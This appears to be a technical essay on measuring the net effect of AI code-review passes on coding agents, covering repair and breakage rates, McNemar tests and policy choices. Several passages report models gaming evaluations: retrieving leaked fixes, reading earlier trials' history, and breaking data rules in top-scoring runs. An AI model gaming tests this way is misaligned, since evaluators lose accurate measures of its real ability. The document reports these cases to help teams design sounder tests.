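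Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) studied 1.02 million pull requests from 207 open-source projects in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*. In projects that adopted AI gradually, or that moved quickly to agents, reviews reached decisions faster than human-only reviews when an agent started them or several agents took part. But review quality did not improve, and most combinations of human and AI reviewers carried a higher quality risk than human review alone.

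The researchers measured review speed as days to a decision per thousand changed lines. On that measure, a two-day review of 4,000 lines is four times as fast as a two-day review of 1,000 lines. Agents tended to take part in reviews of larger changes, so size may account for some of the apparent speed of those reviews.

The quality measure counts "review smells", which are warning signs in the review process and not bugs in the code. Examples are a pull request without a proper description, more than three rounds of requested changes, and a reviewer who handles at least half of an author's pull requests. Any team that runs one AI reviewer on every change will trigger the third warning, however well the reviewer works. The results therefore give no direct evidence that agent review lets more faults through.

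A thorough review also takes time. Charoenwet, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Code Review in the Terminal* that agents that explored the project were more precise but spent substantial effort on exploration and checking. In the public GitHub records with usable timestamps, the median first AI review arrived within five minutes, compared with about 20 minutes for Anthropic's hosted service. The GitHub reviews may be faster partly because they are shallower, but the records aren't enough to confirm this.

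### One developer's second-model reviews

paddo has a model from another company review his changes after Claude has reviewed them. Claude then checks the new findings against the code and discards the ones it considers false. He searched his logs from 20 September to 27 October 2026 and found 51 second-model reviews of changes that Claude had already reviewed. In 45 of them, the second model found at least one bug that Claude confirmed, and in 29 it found a serious one.

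One bug counted a refund twice after a payment service timed out, and Codex and Grok found it independently. Another bug let one user read someone else's files. Catching bugs like these would justify a second review for many teams.

paddo calls his figures "a signal, not a benchmark", and gives several reasons for caution:

- He ran the Claude reviews at medium effort.
- Some code changed between the two reviews, so Claude could not have seen all the bugs that the second model found.
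- The refund pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews that found a serious bug.
- A small model extracted the counts from the logs, and he only spot-checked them.

The 44 serious bugs came from only about ten changes, so the 51 reviews are also not 51 separate tests. The results are more uncertain still because Claude was the judge and could have accepted a false alarm or dismissed a real fault. Most importantly, the logs don't show what another Claude review would have found. In Song's experiment, even a second fresh session of the same model found additional errors.

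paddo's replays of real changes are better evidence that models repeat their own mistakes. He had several models attempt the same changes and checked their work with the tests from the original fixes. On one change, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. GPT-6 Sol omitted the same instruction for users in each of its four runs on another. No model passed the tests for a third change, so switching models does not always help. These replays tested how models write code, but a model that makes the same mistake each time might also overlook it in review.

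### Why reports and experiments differ

Teams describe many useful catches, but experiments on whole projects find little or no average improvement in the share of correct patches. *Autonomous Code Review* (2026) reports 40 completed runs on 12 GitHub issues, in which a model from another company reviewed each patch and the system then tried to fix it. No patch went from failing the hidden tests to passing them, or the reverse.

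Only four of the 40 patches were correct before the review, so the experiment had little chance to detect breakage. Even if the runs had been independent, the result would be compatible with a repair rate of up to about 8% and a breakage rate of more than 50%. Repeated runs on the same 12 issues provide less information than independent runs would, so the result is too weak to contradict the teams' reports.

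The reports and the experiments can also both be right, because they measure different things. A review that stops one user from reading another's files is valuable even if no hidden test covers file access. A team that counts confirmed bugs would include it, but the benchmark score would not change, as happened with one of the real faults in Imbue's experiment.

Anthropic can also tune its reviewer on the faults of one codebase, filter findings by vote and require a person to approve risky changes. Most of the experiments had none of these safeguards. A team with them might get more repairs and fewer breakages from the same model, but it can't tell from its records how much of the benefit came from the safeguards and how much from improvements elsewhere in the process.

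A count of bugs found can also include bugs that earlier reviews introduced. Suppose a review of a correct patch leads an agent to add a faulty check, and the next review finds and removes it. The log would list a confirmed bug and a successful repair, but the patch would be no better than it was before the first review. Some of the bugs in paddo's refund pull request may have arisen this way. In an experiment, this sequence would not raise the share of correct patches, and the developer would have paid for two reviews.

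## How to measure the net effect on a given agent

A team can measure its own agent's repair and breakage rates by saving a set of finished patches and putting copies through different kinds of review. Every review starts from the same code, so a lucky first draft can't make one kind look better than another. The design follows the experiment in which Gao and colleagues had models revise saved programs, but uses patches from whole projects.

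### Preparing the patches

The best tasks are recent changes to the team's own projects that people have finished and tested. For each one, the team restores the project to its state before the change, gives the agent the original request and saves the patch it submits. The team keeps the tests that came with the human change hidden from the agent and uses them to score the patch. The tasks should match the team's usual mix of work, because both rates depend on that mix.

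Before any scoring, someone should check that the hidden tests accept the human solution and reject plausible wrong ones. *SWE-ABS* (2026) automates the second part by generating wrong patches that pass a benchmark's tests, then adding tests to reject them. People still need to review the tests. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, engineers named tests that checked too little as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, while the automated process did so in only 4.1%.

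The agent must also have no way to look up the answer. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix instead of working it out in 63% of its successful SWE-Bench Pro runs. When Cursor sealed the project history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. A review pass gives the agent more time to find a leaked answer, and using that answer would look like a repair. Each run also needs a clean copy of the project. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude gained an unfair advantage in some internal tests by reading the history left by earlier trials.

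The test set needs both correct and wrong patches. If it had only wrong ones, it would favour a reviewer that always edits, because there would be no correct patches for the reviewer to break. If an agent is right 95% of the time, 400 patches will include only about 20 wrong ones, too few to measure the repair rate well. The team can collect extra wrong patches, measure the repair rate α and the break rate β separately, and calculate the net effect as (1 − q)α − qβ, where q is the agent's actual share of correct patches before the extra wrong ones are added.

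### What to compare

| Arm of the test | What happens | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| No review | The team scores the saved patch a second time | How much scores vary by chance |
| Neutral prompt | The agent gets text as long as the review prompt, with no request to find faults, and may edit or stop | The effect of simply giving the agent another turn |
| Report-only review | The agent lists findings but can't edit | Real faults found and false alarms |
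| Review with edits | The agent reviews the patch and may change it | Repairs and breakages |
| Second attempt | The agent starts the task again, and a fixed rule picks one of the two patches | What the same money buys without a review |
| More reasoning | The agent starts the task again with a higher reasoning setting | What the same money buys before the patch is finished |

The second scoring of unreviewed patches is a null test, a comparison with no real difference to find. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of check. If the null test shows several "repairs", the scoring is unreliable and the team should fix it before testing any reviewer.

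The neutral prompt should have the same number of tokens as the review prompt. Gao and colleagues matched their prompts by character count, but those with an outdated error trace still averaged 498 tokens, compared with 452 for those with neutral text.

A report-only review leaves the score unchanged, so the team has to judge the review's findings. If the team normally finds and fixes faults in separate steps, it can give the saved findings to the agent that edits. The team can then tell whether a breakage came from a false alarm or from a bad fix to a real fault.

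The rule for choosing between two attempts can use only information the team would have in normal work, such as visible tests or compiler errors. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, warns that testing with retries triggered by a hidden answer understates what it takes to know when to retry. The rule should also reject attempts in which the agent cheated. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. Agents broke the rules on using data in only 10 of the 312 runs in the main experiment, but those runs included the seven highest scores. After such runs were discarded, picking the best of three attempts reliably gave a better program than a single attempt.

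Second attempts and longer reasoning produce new patches, so their results are noisier than those of a review that starts from a saved patch. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The gap between the best and worst runs of the same set-up ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. At the typical level of variation, detecting a 2-point improvement would take about 9 runs of each agent, and a 1-point improvement about 36. Scores still varied with the model's temperature set to zero, a setting that should remove randomness from its choice of words.

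All arms must start from the same project files, software versions, permissions and time limits. Jarmak abandoned a planned paired comparison because one arm changed the repository before the agent saw it. Reviews that crash or return nothing should stay in the results, since these failures would also happen in normal use.

### A worked example

Suppose a team saves one patch for each of 400 tasks, and 240 of the patches are correct. The team then runs a review that can edit all 400 patches.

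| | Correct after review | Wrong after review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct before** | 232 | 8 | 240 |
| **Wrong before** | 20 | 140 | 160 |
| **Total** | 252 | 148 | 400 |

The repair rate, α, is 20/160, or 0.125. The breakage rate, β, is 8/240, or about 0.033. The review adds a net 12 correct patches, which raises the share of patches that are correct from 60% to 63%.

To check whether that gain could be due to chance, the team can use McNemar's test, which Jarmak recommends for pass-or-fail results on the same tasks. The test uses only the 28 patches whose result changed, not the 372 whose result stayed the same. If the review had no net effect, each change would be equally likely to be a repair or a breakage, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8, in either direction, would be about 3.6% (p = 0.036).

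A test that ignored the pairing would compare 240 correct patches out of 400 with 252 out of 400 and give a p-value of about 0.38. Most of the variation it counted would come from differences in task difficulty, which affect both totals equally.

The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 0.4 to 5.6 points, which suggests that the review helps this agent, but the benefit could be too small to matter. If the neutral prompt had repaired 9 patches and broken 5, simply giving the agent another turn would account for about 4 of the 12 extra correct patches.

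Jarmak advises first choosing the smallest difference that would change the decision, then calculating how many tasks the test needs to detect it. If the true rates were those in the example, a test on 400 patches would have only about a 60% chance of a significant result, and an 80% chance would take more than 600. Even 50 patches would be too few here, because they would yield two or three repairs and one or two breakages. Anthropic's suggestion to start with 20 to 50 tasks is for cases where changes to an agent have large effects.

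The review may have an effect even if the result isn't significant. With 14 repairs and 14 breakages, the estimated change would be zero, but the interval would run from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 2.6. If the team had decided in advance that any change within 1 point was negligible, the result would be inconclusive.

### Applying the result to a better agent

The rates in the example give a break-even accuracy of 0.125/(0.125 + 0.033), or about 79%. Suppose the team switches to an agent that gets 85% of its patches right, so that 340 out of 400 are correct and 60 are wrong. At the same rates, the review would repair 7.5 patches and break 11.3, lowering the share of correct patches by about one point.

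That is a reason to test again, but it isn't a reliable forecast, because both rates may change with the new agent. If its reviews broke patches half as often and repaired them at the same rate, they would add about half a point instead of subtracting one point.

The break-even figure is also imprecise, because it depends on only 20 repairs and 8 breakages. Its 95% interval runs from roughly 63% to 89%, so even if the repair and breakage rates stayed the same, the team couldn't be sure that review would hurt an agent that is right 85% of the time.

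### Repeated runs and unreliable tests

The same reviewer may repair a patch on one run and miss the fault on the next. Jarmak recommends at least three runs of each arm. The team should average the results for each task, because three reviews of one patch give less information than reviews of three different patches.

Treating breakages from the same task as independent can overstate the evidence. In the trial by Gao and colleagues, safeguards prevented 13 breakages. If these had been independent, McNemar's test would give a p-value of about 0.0002. But they came from only three tasks, and the researchers' analysis by task gave a p-value of 0.25.

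McNemar's test doesn't work once the team averages several runs, because a task can then score one-third or two-thirds rather than only pass or fail, as *Code Isn't Memory* (2026) points out. That paper and *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks tasks by how much their scores changed, then compares the ranks of the gains with those of the losses. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for paired results and for groups of related questions, and *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for such comparisons.

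Flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code, create false repairs and false breakages. Suppose they wrongly fail 2% of correct patches each time the team scores them. About five correct patches would fail the first scoring and pass the second, so they would look like repairs, and about five others would look like breakages. The example would then have 25 apparent repairs and 13 apparent breakages. The net gain would still be 12 patches, but the p-value would rise from 0.036 to 0.073.

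Imbue's rule of keeping the lowest of four scores works well for a test that fails half the time, because the patch will nearly always get a failing score. But it makes scores less consistent for a test that fails 10% of the time. Two scorings of the same patch would disagree 45% of the time, compared with 18% if each scoring used a single run.

A better approach is to run the hidden tests many times on the human solution beforehand and repair or remove any whose results vary. Twenty runs have an 88% chance of exposing a test that fails 10% of the time. The team can also store each score with a fingerprint of the code, as Gao and colleagues did, so that a patch the reviewer left unchanged keeps its original score. A patch that makes a previously reliable test flaky has a real fault and should count as wrong.

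### Looking for faults the tests miss

*What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified in which an average of 7.8% of the patches that passed the tests were incorrect. At that rate, about 19 of the 240 passing patches in the example would be wrong, nearly as many as the review repaired.

A team should therefore inspect a random sample, concentrating on patches that the review edited without changing their test result. Suppose 60 such patches passed both before and after the review. The team inspects 30 and finds that the review broke two in ways the tests missed. That suggests about four in the whole group, which would raise the number of breakages from 8 to 12 and lower the net gain from 12 to 8. The estimate is rough because it rests on only two cases, but it is large enough to justify inspecting the other 30.

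Edits that add behaviour deserve extra attention. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), faulty additional changes accounted for 36.4% of the patches that were certainly incorrect despite passing the tests. If the team inspects a larger share of these edits than of others, it has to correct for that when it estimates the total.

The inspectors shouldn't know which version came from the review. They can use the categories from METR's study of maintainers: patches that failed to solve the problem, patches that broke other code and patches that were merely poorly written. They should also look at some patches that failed the tests, because overly strict tests can reject good patches. METR's maintainers found this in only one of the 27 issues they checked, but the rate may be higher for tests that nobody has screened.

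### What to report beside the net score

A gain of three points doesn't tell a team how much work the review creates or how bad the breakages are. The record for the example might look like this:

| Measure | Result for 400 patches |
|---|---|
| Breakages | 6 minor, 2 serious |
| Findings | 45 real faults, 60 other valid suggestions, 45 false alarms |
| Patches edited | 120 |
| Lines changed in an edited patch | Median 9, largest 210 |
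| Added waiting time per patch | Median 6 minutes |
| Model cost | $400 |
| Time people spent reading the edits | 4 hours |

The findings are sorted into the categories from *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for code reviewers. Its "usefulness rate" counts both real faults and valid suggestions. For these findings, the rate is 105 out of 150, or 70%, but only 30% of the findings identify a real fault. A team that wants fewer bugs should report both figures. Pereira and colleagues also found that pushing a reviewer to find more bugs increased the number of useless comments.

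Counts of changed lines and unrequested edits don't measure damage. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the 14B model changed 81.5% of the correct programs when given an outdated error trace but broke only 25%.

The team should include failed calls and discarded attempts in the cost and record the date of the prices. Cost also depends on how much of the prompt the provider can reuse from an earlier call at a discount. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimated that the same job on the same model cost $0.08 with one agent and $1.86 with another, mostly because of differences in this reuse. A review in the original session and one in a fresh session may reuse very different amounts, so the team should measure the cost of each.

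### When a breakage costs more than a repair saves

Fixing a fault during self-review saves little if a person would have caught it anyway, but a change that breaks working code can reach users because nobody expected that code to fail.

Suppose each repair in the example saves a developer 1.5 hours, each minor breakage adds one hour of work, and each serious one adds nine. The 20 repairs save 30 hours, and the 8 breakages add 24. An average breakage therefore adds three hours, twice what a repair saves, so the weight λ is 2. The break-even accuracy falls from 79% to about 65%, and the agent, at 60%, is just below it.

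The review saves six hours before anyone reads its edits. Reading them takes four hours, so the team pays $400 to save two hours. If the review were free and its edits needed no reading, it would be worthwhile as long as the average breakage wasted less than 2.5 times as much time as the average repair saved, because there were 20 repairs and 8 breakages.

The significant p-value doesn't apply to this weighted result. One more serious breakage would turn the six-hour gain into a three-hour loss. A rough 95% interval is wide, from a loss of 23 hours to a gain of 35, mainly because two serious breakages account for so much of the lost time. A team that worries about rare, serious breakages needs a larger test, or a rule that the agent must get approval before editing the riskiest code.

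### Choosing a policy

| Policy | Results that would support it |
|---|---|
| Drop the pass | The weighted gain doesn't cover the cost, or a second attempt or more reasoning gives more for the same money |
| Keep it report-only | The reviewer finds real faults, but its edits break too much, and people have time to check the findings |
| Let it edit behind tests | The visible tests block most breakages and few repairs |
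| Use it only on risky changes | Most of the net gain comes from a group of changes that the team can identify in advance |

The team can estimate the effect of a test gate from the edits it has already saved. Suppose the visible tests would have rejected 5 of the 8 breakages, but also 2 of the 20 repairs because of an outdated test. Restoring the original patch in those cases would leave 18 repairs and 3 breakages, a net gain of 15 patches instead of 12. If the agent can try again after a rejection, the team needs a new run, because the saved edits don't include those retries.

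To decide whether to review only some changes, the team can split the results by a measure of risk chosen before seeing them, such as whether a patch affects payments or stored data. Suppose 100 of the 400 patches count as risky. The review repaired 12 of those and broke 1, while among the other 300 it repaired 8 and broke 7. Reviewing only the risky patches would give a net gain of 11 correct patches, compared with 12 from reviewing them all, and would cut the number of reviews by three-quarters. It would also avoid seven of the eight breakages, though the remaining one could be serious.

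Any policy chosen this way will look somewhat better than it is, because the team picked it for doing well on these patches. The same applies to a review prompt that the team adjusted until the score improved. Jarmak recommends setting aside some tasks at the start and using them only for the final comparison. Once it has studied the failures on those tasks and changed the prompt in response, the team needs new tasks.

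If the result is inconclusive but the review's findings are worth reading, a report-only review is a cautious choice. If not, the team can save money by leaving the pass out until it has more patches to test.

After adopting a policy, the team can continue the comparison in normal work by skipping the review for a random share of low-risk changes and tracking reverts and reported bugs for the same length of time in both groups. Random assignment makes this comparison fairer than one based on the revert rates that companies publish. Serious faults are rare, so the comparison could take months, and a new model may be released before it is finished. The team would then need to repeat the test on saved patches, using patches written by the new model.
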